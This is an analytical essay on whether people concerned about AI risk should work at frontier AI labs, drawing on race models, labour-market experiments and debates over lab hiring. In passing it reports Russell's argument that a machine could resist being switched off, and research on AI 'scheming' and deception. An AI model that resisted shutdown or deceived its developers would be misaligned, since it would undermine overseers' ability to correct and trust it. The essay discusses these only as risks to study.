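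The freedom to criticise his former employer helped this work a lot, because he would have found it hard to publish a story of AI companies losing control of their systems while one of those companies paid him. But a large readership is not evidence that any lab changed its plans, and nobody can know what he would have achieved by staying. His time at OpenAI also gave his warnings some of their authority. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites him as an example of how current and former lab employees can use their expertise and influence. So his career is better evidence for leaving a lab and speaking out than for the graduate's refusal to join one.

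### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours runs a job board listing vacancies it thinks can help with the world's most serious problems. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that the board should stop sending talented people to a company that had broken its promises. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power at the time to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. According to Raemon, it provided nowhere near that much and disbanded the team when its leader left. Raemon also cited the agreements that silenced former employees. He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but only if they were unusually skilled at resisting its culture, and he doubted that 80,000 Hours would find them through a public advertisement.

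Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, but he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. The board had already limited its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is safer if the models don't leak. He also thought safety jobs could be worthwhile even when the people in them had little political power.

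Raemon doubted that the company's labels meant much, and put a 60% chance on one advertised alignment job being capabilities work with "token lip service to alignment". Barnes thought the team's description made that unlikely, and said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year or stated a new goal with less focus on safety. Outsiders could check both, but neither would show whether a team's research sped up AI more than it made AI safer, which was many critics' concern.

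Others objected to the advertisement more than to the job. They argued that anyone capable of improving safety at OpenAI would already know about the company, so the listing would mainly reassure people who were unsure about applying. They also argued that readers would take it as approval, whatever Barnes intended. A defender of the listings relied on the adverse-selection argument.

About a month later, Barnes had changed the board's description of OpenAI to say that the board "posts" jobs there instead of recommending them, and to mention concerns about the company's treatment of employees. For all three leading labs, a warning about "doing harm" had replaced a neutral reference to "considerations".

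The policy has since become stricter in tone, but the job board still includes OpenAI. In a 2026 version of its *OpenAI* page, 80,000 Hours expresses concern about the company's safety record and recommends almost none of its jobs except those in safety and security, which it says could be extremely important if OpenAI creates AGI in the next decade. Its latest listing has 28 jobs at OpenAI, 28 at Google DeepMind and 39 at Anthropic, all in safety, policy and security.

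Meanwhile, the 80,000 Hours job board has been steering more of its users towards AI in general. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced in July that it would no longer post mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change. He thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years, and believed that experienced people would do more good by working on that. Many of the board's AI jobs are outside the labs, at research nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so a reader who follows his advice can still refuse to work for OpenAI.

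## The case against judging the field by its researchers' attitudes

307th and Soares disagree about what worried researchers should do, but both think those choices matter. Other people doubt that it matters whether AI researchers fear a catastrophe. Some think how carefully anyone builds AI depends on companies and competition, however the staff feel. Others think concern about AI risk is the wrong trait to look for, because the risk is low or because people who fear it are no better at preventing it.

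### Companies that act against their employees' wishes

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik imagines a company that follows only its financial interests. The company can't lose more than everything it has, so the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. It must choose between option A, which has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, and option B, which is certain to lose it 20% of its market share. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, A costs it 10% of that value on average and B costs 20%, so it should choose A. It would prefer B only if A's chance of destroying the world were above 20%.

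The employees should all prefer B to A, since under A they would die with everyone else. Kovarik describes several ways the company could still end up choosing A.

One is selective hiring. People's guesses about the danger vary, and if the company hires only those who guess low, its whole staff will sincerely but mistakenly support A. It could also hire people who are too shy to object.

Another is to fire or sideline anyone who dissents. If someone more obedient takes over the work, the objector has lost a job and prevented nothing. Complying therefore looks rational to each employee unless all of them, and anyone who might replace them, can refuse together.

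The company could also divide up information. If recognising the danger requires knowing three separate facts, and three teams know one fact each and seldom talk, no one will be alarmed. Kovarik expects most of this to happen without a plan, because companies compete and the successful ones tend to have habits that protect their profits.

He calls the list "an existence proof rather than an accurate picture" of AI companies. He doesn't know which mechanisms matter most in real labs, and he allows that their overall effect could even be to make companies behave more responsibly. His argument therefore shows that decent employees do not guarantee a decent company, but it does not show that their decency has no effect.

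Selective hiring supports 307th's side, because it works by filling the company with people who see little danger, and a lab could not use it if every candidate were worried. Firing dissenters is a better reason to think attitudes don't matter, because it works even when all the staff want the company to stop. But Kovarik points out that replacing people causes delays and that the replacements are probably less skilled, or the company would have hired them in the first place. He therefore advises employees not to go along with things they oppose.

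Leo Gao doubts that divided information has mattered much at OpenAI so far, but companies also control what their researchers publish. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who said policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications. The review affected which projects researchers were willing to start, because they didn't want to spend months on a paper the company might not release. This is one anonymous account, but it shows how a company can discourage research into its own risks without changing anyone's mind about them.

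A commenter on Kovarik's post offered a more sympathetic explanation. Employees may support a risky step because they think that if their company went bankrupt, a less responsible one would gain power. This is similar to the reasoning of the Anthropic researcher who accepts the harm of faster AI in exchange for influence. The commenter found it worrying that people at so many companies believe this about their own. If they are all comparing their company with the others, some of them must be wrong.

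### A race in which every team fears disaster

Competition could make AI dangerous even if everyone inside each lab agreed about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to create the first powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

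A team receives 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they think a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams both start with a safety level of 0.8, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it was already going to win, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Overall, the team gains about 0.003 by making the cut.

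The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. The winner's AI then causes a disaster half the time, and each team receives 0.25 on average. Both would prefer to stay at total safety, where each would receive 0.5 on average, but neither can trust the other to stay there.

When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each sets its safety level at µ/(e*n*), up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the two-team case.

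| Race | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Five teams instead of two | 0.20 | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.75 instead of 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| µ of 2 instead of 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

The row for an enmity of 0.75 matters most for people who fear AI. Each team in that row considers disaster the worst outcome, valuing it at zero and losing to a safe rival at 0.25, yet together the teams still accept a one-in-three chance of disaster.

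A higher µ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. More information makes the race more dangerous. In the first case in the table, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, and by the same amount if they learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

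The model accounts for concern about AI risk through the enmity figure, e. Because the payoffs run from 0 for disaster to 1 for winning, e compares how much a team minds losing with how much it minds disaster. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −1. Losing is then halfway between the other two, so e is 0.5, which the table shows is low enough for total safety. Teams that dread disaster more therefore take more care. Their concern fails to protect them only when it is too weak to offset the number of rivals and the rewards of cutting corners.

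Even one concerned team helps. Armstrong and colleagues suggest letting enmity differ between teams but do not work out the result. If one team has an enmity of 0.5 and the other stays at 1, the same reasoning gives safety levels of about 0.78 for the concerned team and 0.68 for the other. The concerned team wins only about 40% of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 28%. Part of the improvement comes from the unconcerned team, which takes more precautions because its rival now skips fewer of them.

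So the race model is a poor argument for ignoring attitudes altogether. It suggests that the attitudes that matter are those of whoever sets a lab's level of safety. Because the model treats each team as a single person, it can't show whether an engineer's fears would affect that decision. Kovarik's mechanisms are reasons to think they might not.

The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that developers must be safe in at least some respects for their AI to work well in the real world. This is true of faults that users notice, but it is much less reassuring about a fault that stays hidden until a system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, because no customer would complain about it beforehand.

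The model also leaves out the possibility that a team could stop and persuade the others to stop too. *A frontier AI company should shut down* challenges the common excuse that someone else would build the technology anyway. It argues that governments would take the risk more seriously if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product might kill everyone. No frontier lab has shut down for this reason, although OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026.

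### The claim that nobody can change course

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that even the companies have little choice, because physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the future of technology. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They think AI that fully replaces human workers is inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it.

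Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for two inventors filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations that had no contact with each other developed irrigation, monumental buildings and bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible.

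They claim that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as they expect AI to do. In their view, the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, lack such an advantage. The United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do much the same job, whereas countries kept building nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning might take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so it is not surprising that nobody has pursued it in the one generation since it became feasible.

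Luke Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* with his own historical cases. He also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since he co-founded a company that develops AI meant to serve individual users instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at independently. But the Aztecs, whom they use as an example, put wheels on children's toys and did not use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push carts and wheelbarrows. A determinist might answer that every society gets the wheel eventually, but Drago objects that no evidence could count against a theory that allows unlimited time.

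His example of renewable energy is more useful because people deliberately changed the order in which technologies improved. Governments and investors paid to develop renewables when fossil fuels were still far cheaper. Costs fell as production grew, and renewable energy is now competitive. This shows that people can choose to develop the less harmful version of a technology before the market would have rewarded it. It doesn't refute the claim that people will eventually build anything with an overwhelming advantage, since nobody had to give up energy.

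Predictions that nobody can stop a technology have also been wrong. Dave Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, recalls that after Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and WIRED magazine published predictions that a privately funded rogue laboratory or China would clone a human instead. Nobody has yet cloned a person, according to an opinion article in the Guardian, which adds that the only scientist to genetically engineer humans went to prison. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) finds that people delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Cloning is still a weak precedent for AI, because companies already earn far more from AI than anyone was earning from human cloning.

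Barnett has also worried that a lasting ban on AI progress would require a global police state. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* responds that restrictions on other technologies have not led to one. But worrying about the consequences of a ban is different from believing that a ban is impossible.

Barnett and colleagues concede that restrictions may delay a technology. Someone who thinks alignment researchers need a few more years could accept almost everything else in their essay and still want that delay.

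*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, makes a similar point using the British Empire. Britain was always going to lose America, Canada, Australia and India, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died when India did. This is the best of the historical replies because it accepts that the outcome is fixed and shows why it still matters how it comes about, though it does not show that individual engineers decide that.

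Drago also thinks Mechanize is inconsistent because it calls automation inevitable and then advertises for engineers at the end of the essay. That seems unfair, since Mechanize's founders say people can hasten automation. But the advertisement makes sense only if good engineers affect when automation arrives, and Soares needs only that premise to ask them not to help.

### People who judge the risk low

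The other main objection is that fear is not the right attitude, even if researchers' attitudes affect AI. Some of its supporters are leading scientists who have thought about the danger for years and reject the arguments that AI is dangerous.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company. He has repeatedly called language models a dead end, and argues that they don't understand the physical world and cannot plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. He also thinks people wrongly expect intelligent machines to want power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the human drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, and that machines would have no such drive unless people gave them one.

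Stuart Russell replies that a machine can have a reason to stop people from switching it off even without a drive to dominate. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is off. LeCun's doubts about language models concern how soon human-level AI will arrive and what design it will have, because he hopes to build a different kind of AI that overcomes their limits. Whether that AI would be safe depends on the argument about goals, which his doubts don't address.

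Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have different reasons for doubt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it. A company has little reason to hand important decisions to an AI that has not proved reliable, and it can use audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep control. They worry about accidents, misuse and inequality, and want to make societies more resilient to them. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence, partly because keeping AI in a few hands could make societies less resilient.

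They also doubt that competition always punishes safety. In self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and has outlasted less careful rivals. Uber sold its self-driving business after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after one of them dragged a pedestrian. But a car crash is visible, and regulators can suspend a permit the next day. The example is less reassuring if the first serious failure of an advanced AI leaves no chance to correct it.

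Sceptics and people worried about AI risk disagree less than it may seem. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions. They also agreed that a very capable AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon they expect such a system.

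Like the OpenAI employee who thinks the odds of extinction are tiny, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will take precautions. But they rely on customers, regulators and the organisations that use AI, rather than on the fears of the engineers who build it. A lab full of their supporters could be safe if they are right, but it would have lost the people most likely to notice if those outsiders failed to act.

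A person can also think a disaster unlikely and still prepare for it. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge, for which a cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay to cross, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected number, mostly in heavy trucks. An AI researcher who is careful only in the accountant's sense will make modest forecasts and may take modest precautions. So it may be more useful to ask researchers what they would do about a 5% risk than whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

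### Carefulness and competence

Concern about AI risk doesn't make anyone good at their job. Suppose a lab needs an engineer to build an isolated computer system for testing dangerous models. One candidate thinks talk of extinction is silly but checks every network connection twice. Another lies awake worrying about superintelligence but forgets to close a network connection. Most people who fear AI should want the lab to hire the first candidate.

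In this example, everyone already knows what the engineer should check. Researchers also have to decide which dangers to look for, and their beliefs matter more there. Someone who thinks it absurd that a model would deceive its developers is unlikely to invent a test for deception, even if they run existing tests carefully. Once a worried researcher has invented the test, a careful sceptic can run it. A lab may therefore need some people who fear unusual failures and many more who are simply thorough. That is a weaker demand than 307th's wish for a field led by people who take the risk very seriously.

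Concern about AI risk also does not make leaders act cautiously. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It attributes to him the belief that AI has a 10 to 25% chance of being catastrophic for civilisation, and objects that he has painted a rosy picture of the technology while building it. It argues that if Anthropic thinks its rivals force it to charge ahead, the company should be begging world leaders to end the race. Amodei has since called publicly for a slower pace, but for years he was more worried than most of his profession while running one of the leading companies.

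These cases show that concern about AI risk is a poor substitute for evidence of competence or restraint, but it could still be useful alongside them. If two engineers are equally careful, the one who also thinks about catastrophe will probably notice some dangers that the other misses, unless worrying about AI has biased their judgement.

### An insular community

Transformer, an outlet that covers AI, argues that researchers who worry about existential risk have built "a parallel universe for knowledge creation". They have their own training programmes, donors and forums, and can spend a career in AI safety without much contact with sceptics. Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its best-known funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the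 transition to powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from an outlet that has ties to the community.

According to the article, many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends, colleagues or partners at frontier labs. The people who judge a lab's safety may therefore know the people who built its models. The article's sources generally thought that researchers handled such conflicts in good faith, but a small group can still reinforce each other's mistakes. To join the AI Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers discuss their work, even people who work on alignment professionally must win the trust of existing members.

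This matters for 307th's argument because a field that selected people for their concern about AI risk would have its own bias. People who already expect AI to turn against its developers may see rebellion in ambiguous behaviour. The article quotes researchers who make this criticism of work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. They compare that work to experiments about fifty years ago in which scientists convinced themselves that apes had learned human language. The critics take scheming seriously and want researchers to study it more rigorously.

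Insularity may also lead too many people to work on the same problem. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the rush into mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that newcomers ignore its conferences and rediscover its methods. If these critics are right, hiring more people who share the community's concerns will put more researchers on a popular method without producing many new ideas.

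This is partly because universities were not interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. At the time, anyone who wanted to work on it had to find colleagues and money elsewhere. Interest has since grown, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. The newcomers may bring different views, although the programme still depends on a small group of donors.

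Another defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that labs can make enormous progress in that time. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers give the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons for researchers to publish online first, but weaker reasons for never asking sceptics to check the work, since they could still do so after publishing. Krueger found that safety researchers outside universities gave other excuses, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

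The community's defenders can also point to its results, though how much credit it deserves for interpretability research is disputed. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that the research has plainly made progress on its own terms. Another doubted that people worried about AI risk had made much difference, because AI companies have commercial reasons to understand their models and might have done the research anyway.

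## What changes when a concerned researcher leaves or stays away

307th's argument assumes that when a concerned researcher leaves a lab, someone less concerned takes her place. Soares's request makes sense only if the lab moves more slowly without her. Both effects can follow from the same resignation, and their sizes depend on whom the lab hires next, how skilled that person is, and what was limiting the lab's progress.

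### How attitudes sort a workforce

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations are largely products of the people in them. He named three routes by which an organisation ends up with a particular kind of person: attraction (who applies), selection (whom it hires) and attrition (who leaves). He restated the idea in *People Management in Work Organizations* (2020) with the example of accounting firms and advertising agencies, which differ because different kinds of people go into the two occupations.

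All three routes could reduce concern at an AI lab. Someone who fears AI may never apply, a hiring manager may prefer a candidate with no doubts about the product, and a researcher who becomes alarmed may resign. Public warnings against lab work mainly affect who applies and who resigns, so a lab can't undo their effect by changing its interviews. Attraction can also raise concern at a lab, since a reputation for safety may draw worried researchers away from its rivals. Concern then rises at one company and falls at the others while the field as a whole stays the same, so a count at a single lab is a poor guide to the field.

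Schneider's theory has stronger evidence for its predicted result, that personality differs between organisations, than for its first step, attraction. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found such differences. But the same pattern would appear if organisations changed the people who worked in them. *Do People Make the Place?* tested attraction by giving people job offers from two organisations and asking them to accept one. People who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but not in any of the other needs measured, which is only weak support. Both studies concern general traits, and an objection to the work itself might sort people more sharply.

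The job can also change the people who stay. Byrnes and 80,000 Hours both warn that colleagues can gradually shift a newcomer's views. A researcher who sees a model misbehave in her own tests may also become more worried after joining. A survey of current staff can't separate these changes from the effects of who joins and who leaves, because it misses everyone who left or never applied.

### Who takes a harmful job

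The best experimental evidence on sorting by conscience comes from economics. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, set up small labour markets in Zurich and observed who took jobs that did harm. (This Schneider is Florian, an economist.)

The economists first measured each participant's honesty. Participants said what number they would report for each possible roll of a die, and higher reports earned them more money. A false report could cost another person money and harm a good cause. The economists classed people as less moral if they lied at least once to earn more and never lied in a way that earned them less. They classed everyone else as more moral.

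In the first experiment, 240 participants competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds, each naming the lowest wage they would accept. In some groups, the job was to give a client good advice. In the others, it was to recommend an option that would cost the client money and remove a malaria treatment from a donation to UNICEF. Less moral participants took the harmful job in about 76% of rounds and more moral participants in about 50%, a gap of 26.6 percentage points. There was no such gap for the harmless job. The harmful job also paid between 1.5 and 3 Swiss francs more per round.

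The more moral participants might have refused because each refusal could prevent some harm. In the second experiment, with 354 participants, refusing a job no longer prevented it. Each harmful job involved spreading a false claim about gun deaths and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns against gun regulation. Every round had four such jobs, and a computer did any that people would not do for an acceptable wage. Workers could pay 0.20 francs to move less of the money, which the computer never did. A participant who cared only about results therefore had a good reason to take the job.

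Participants who were more moral still took the job less often, in about 44% of rounds compared with 65% for the others. The gap of 21.5 points was nearly as large as in the first experiment. When the job helped the gun-safety charity instead, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Many conscientious people avoid work they consider wrong even when someone else will certainly do it, which is close to what 307th fears. Their absence also mattered, because across the harmful and helpful jobs, more moral workers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for less moral workers.

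However, workers in harmful jobs were 17.2 points more likely to pay to limit the harm than workers in helpful jobs were to pay to increase the good. Florian Schneider and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Higher pay may explain much of the difference, which shrank to 9.9 points and was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for wages. Some workers may also have wanted to make up for taking a bad job. Workers selected for weak consciences can therefore behave better than that selection would suggest, at least when limiting harm costs them little.

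The two experiments also show why an employer's budget affects whether it can replace people who refuse a job. In the first, the simulated firms had limits on what they would pay, so some jobs stayed empty. Markets for harmless work converged on six filled jobs a round, while markets for harmful work averaged fewer than four. In the second, refusals changed who did the work and what it cost, but not how much got done. A well-funded frontier lab probably resembles the second case for ordinary engineering jobs, but it may resemble the first for jobs that require skills very few people have, whatever the pay.

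Refusals may also raise wages outside laboratory experiments. In Swiss data, industries that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, after adjustment for many differences between workers and jobs. Other features of those industries could explain part of the gap. If a stigma against AI labs had a similar effect, it would make research more expensive and raise pay for the people who ignored the stigma.

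These percentages don't apply directly to AI, because most participants agreed that the harmful job was wrong. Only 11.6% thought it ethical to take money from the gun-safety charity for the NRA. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether their work is harmful, and an honest engineer who expects AI to cure diseases has no reason to refuse a lab job.

### Exit and voice

A concerned researcher can object to what her lab does only while someone inside is willing to listen. The economist Albert Hirschman called objecting from within "voice" and leaving "exit". *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1994, an extract from his 1970 book) describes how voice weakens when a firm's most quality-conscious customers, or an organisation's most valuable members, leave. These people notice a decline first and would have complained most effectively. After they leave, the organisation hears fewer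 complaints, although its problems are no smaller.

One resignation can also silence people who stay at the lab. If two researchers on a team think a safety test is too short and one of them quits, the other has to argue alone. She may hesitate, and a manager may mistake her hesitation for agreement.

The threat of leaving can give a researcher's objections more weight, but only until she leaves. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who is hard to replace and might leave than to one who will stay whatever happens. So the researchers who could slow a lab most by resigning are often the ones whose objections carry most weight if they stay. An easily replaced engineer has less influence whether she stays or leaves, although she can still report a fault that nobody else has seen.

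Leaving can be a form of protest, or what Hirschman called voice. He thought the hippies of his day were closer to voice than earlier Americans who had simply moved away, because the hippies left ordinary society so conspicuously. Kokotajlo's public departure from OpenAI was similar. By contrast, a graduate who quietly declines a lab's offer gives up any future influence inside the lab without telling anyone outside why.

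### A worked example of 100 resignations

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are concerned about AI risk. One hundred of the concerned researchers resign, and the lab hires 90 replacements, of whom 5% on average are concerned. The lab then has 990 researchers, about 104.5 of them concerned, so the concerned share falls from 20% to 10.6%.

Suppose also that the lab's pace is proportional to its number of researchers. It now works at 99% of its former speed, so a five-year project takes about 18 days longer. If the lab replaces only 50 of the people who left, the delay grows to about 96 days, but the concerned share is 10.8%, almost the same as before.

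| Leavers replaced | Researchers afterwards | Concerned share | Delay to a five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10.5% | None |
| 90 | 990 | 10.6% | About 18 days |
| 50 | 950 | 10.8% | About 96 days |
| 0 | 900 | 11.1% | About 203 days |

The number of departing staff the lab replaces determines the delay but hardly affects the share of its staff who are concerned. That share falls because so many concerned people left. It would recover somewhat, to 14.6%, if half of the 90 new hires were concerned, but the delay would still be 18 days.

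This helps to explain why people in the debate talk past each other. Someone who thinks labs can't easily find good researchers has a reason to expect more delay, but no reason to expect the remaining staff to be much more concerned. Evidence that labs can fill every post removes the reason to expect delay, but it doesn't prove that losing concerned staff makes a lab more dangerous, because that depends on what those staff would have done.

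If the lab assigned people at random to teams of five, about 67% of teams would include at least one concerned researcher before the resignations and about 43% afterwards. That loss is substantial if one worried person is enough to get a neglected danger discussed, but it matters much less if managers make the decision anyway.

If a single concerned researcher in this example resigns and the lab has a 90% chance of replacing her, the expected delay to the five-year project is a little over four hours, and the concerned share falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. These numbers aren't enough to decide whether she should leave, because the harm or benefit of advanced AI could be so large that she might reasonably care about both effects.

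### When a lab grows

Hiring can lower the share of concerned employees even if nobody resigns. In a second illustration, a lab grows from 100 employees, half of them concerned, to 800, and 10% of the 700 new hires are concerned. The number of concerned employees rises from 50 to 120, but their share falls from 50% to 15%.

If 25 of the original 50 had resigned and the lab had replaced them with people as likely to be concerned as its other new hires, the share would be about 12% instead of 15%. Growth accounts for most of the decline in both cases.

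The number of concerned employees matters for safety research, because a large programme needs many people and 120 can do more than 50. Their share matters more when they threaten to stop work. If half of a company's staff refuse to build a system, the company has to negotiate, but if 15% refuse, it may be able to continue without them. Dilution can therefore leave a company with more safety research and less resistance from its staff.

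Persuading concerned researchers to stay would not reverse dilution. To keep half its staff concerned about AI risk, the lab would have needed 350 concerned people among its 700 new hires, and its usual recruitment produced 70. When concerned researchers stay away, this becomes harder, because the lab has fewer of them to recruit just when it is hiring fastest.

### Researchers who are hard to replace

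The first example assumes that all researchers contribute equally, which is unlikely. If the replacements are less productive than the people who left, a lab can lose a lot of time even after filling nearly every empty post. Suppose the 100 people who leave are each twice as productive as everyone else, including their 90 replacements. The lab would lose a tenth of its output instead of a hundredth, and the five-year project would take about 203 days longer instead of 18.

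Scientists who died unexpectedly young provide some evidence on how well a field copes with losing exceptional people, because death, unlike resignation, doesn't select people who have lost faith in their field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after eminent life scientists died, their collaborators published less in the affected field, while people who had not worked with them published markedly more. These outsiders also drew on different earlier research.

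In a working-paper version based on 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase in articles by non-collaborators at 8.6%, and the additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites an estimate that collaborators' publication rates fall by 5% to 8% after such a death.

The decline among collaborators suggests that colleagues cannot fully make up for the loss of an exceptional researcher. Judging by the growth among outsiders, other people seem to fill some of the gap, but with different ideas. This weakens the argument that a resignation changes nothing because somebody else will do the same work. It also complicates the argument for staying, because a celebrated safety researcher who stays might sustain a valuable programme or might discourage newcomers from trying something better.

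The comparison with AI labs has limits. Any qualified outsider can enter an academic field and publish, but outsiders need a lab's permission to study its unreleased models. That should make exceptional people harder to replace inside a lab. But a researcher who resigns can join a competitor, so her departure slows AI only if she does less capabilities research afterward. Article counts are also a rough measure of progress, because one important result can matter more than a hundred ordinary papers.

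### Computing power

Computing power, rather than the number of researchers, may limit a lab's pace. AI research requires experiments on chips, and if a lab has more ideas than chips to test them on, a resignation frees computing power for someone else. In the extreme case, the lab loses only the weakest experiment in its queue and hardly slows down.

A less extreme assumption is that a lab's pace rises with the square root of its number of researchers, so a lab with four times as many people works twice as fast. In the first example, the delay would then fall from 18 days to about 9 if the lab replaced 90 of the researchers who left, and from 96 days to about 47 if it replaced 50. The make-up of the staff would change as much as before. The case for withdrawing to gain time is weaker the more computing power limits progress.

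Choosing which experiments to run also matters more when chips are scarce. If a lab has enough chips for only half of the experiments its staff propose, somebody must decide whether a test for deception takes priority over a test of a faster training method. A concerned researcher who controls that decision may have influence far out of proportion to her share of the staff, while one who only submits proposals may achieve little if her manager always puts them last.

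### When AI does the research

The examples so far assume that people do all of a lab's research. If AI systems do part of it, the effect of a resignation depends on whether those systems replace researchers or make them more productive.

If AI systems simply replace researchers, resignations will delay a lab less. If a quarter of the progress in the first example came from AI systems and continued regardless of who resigned, the delay would fall from 18 days to about 14 with 90 leavers replaced, and from 96 days to about 71 with 50 replaced. If AI's share of the progress kept growing, even mass resignations would eventually cause little delay.

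AI may instead make each researcher more productive. If every researcher directs a large group of AI agents, losing one researcher also idles her agents, at least until a colleague takes them over. If all researchers gain equally, losing 1% of them still slows the lab by about 1%. The people best at directing agents could become harder to replace than anyone is now. Resignations may therefore still matter under automation, but their number becomes a worse guide to their effect.

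Automation should make it more important that the people who set research priorities care about risk. When hundreds of engineers carry out a research plan, any of them may question it, explain why a test is inadequate or refuse to continue. If AI agents do most of that work, a small group can pursue the same plan with fewer people seeing it. The remaining leaders and supervisors would then have to notice and act on more of the problems that ordinary staff raise now.

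Those leaders might still not be free to act on their concern. Competitors would have automated research too, and the race described by Armstrong and colleagues could push cautious leaders just as hard as before to cut safety. Executives may also already make all the decisions that matter, in which case automation would not increase their authority and would only remove employees who might have resisted it.

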